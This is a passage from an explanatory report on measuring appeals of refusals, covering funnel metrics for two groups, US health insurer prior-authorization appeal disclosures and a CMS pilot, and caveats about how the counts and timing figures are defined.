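The deployer corrects 60 of every 1,000 refusals in the first group and only 18 in the second. This gap does not show up in the reversal rate, because both groups win 60% of the challenges they complete. In both groups, 15% of people who open the notice begin a challenge. The second group falls behind because fewer people open the notice and most of those who start the form do not finish it. Translating the notice and the form would be a better first step than encouraging people to appeal.

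US health insurers publish much less than this. As KFF points out, an insurer that reports only that it reversed 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. CMS offers a standard template, but most insurers use their own formats. Some publish more than they must. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 refusals of non-urgent requests, 152 appeals and 147 approvals after appeal. Readers can calculate from these counts that people appealed about 6% of refusals and won 97% of the appeals. The 6% figure is approximate because some of the appeals may concern refusals from the year before.

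CMS is also testing more detailed reports through a pilot that collects data on Medicare Advantage coverage decisions and appeals for each type of service (Mulcahy, 2025, *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*). The data could show, for instance, whether an insurer's refusals and reversals are concentrated in nursing home care, but not how many patients read the denial letter or gave up halfway through the appeal form.

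The counts need careful definitions. Tracking software can record an email as opened when nobody has read it, and a deployer usually can't tell whether anyone opened a letter. Percentages for small groups are erratic and may make individuals identifiable. Following everyone refused in a given month until their cases end is better than dividing one year's appeals by the same year's refusals, which can leave a backlog out of the figures. If a deployer answers 60 of 100 challenges in 20 days each and leaves the other 40 waiting for more than six months, the median time among answered cases is still 20 days.
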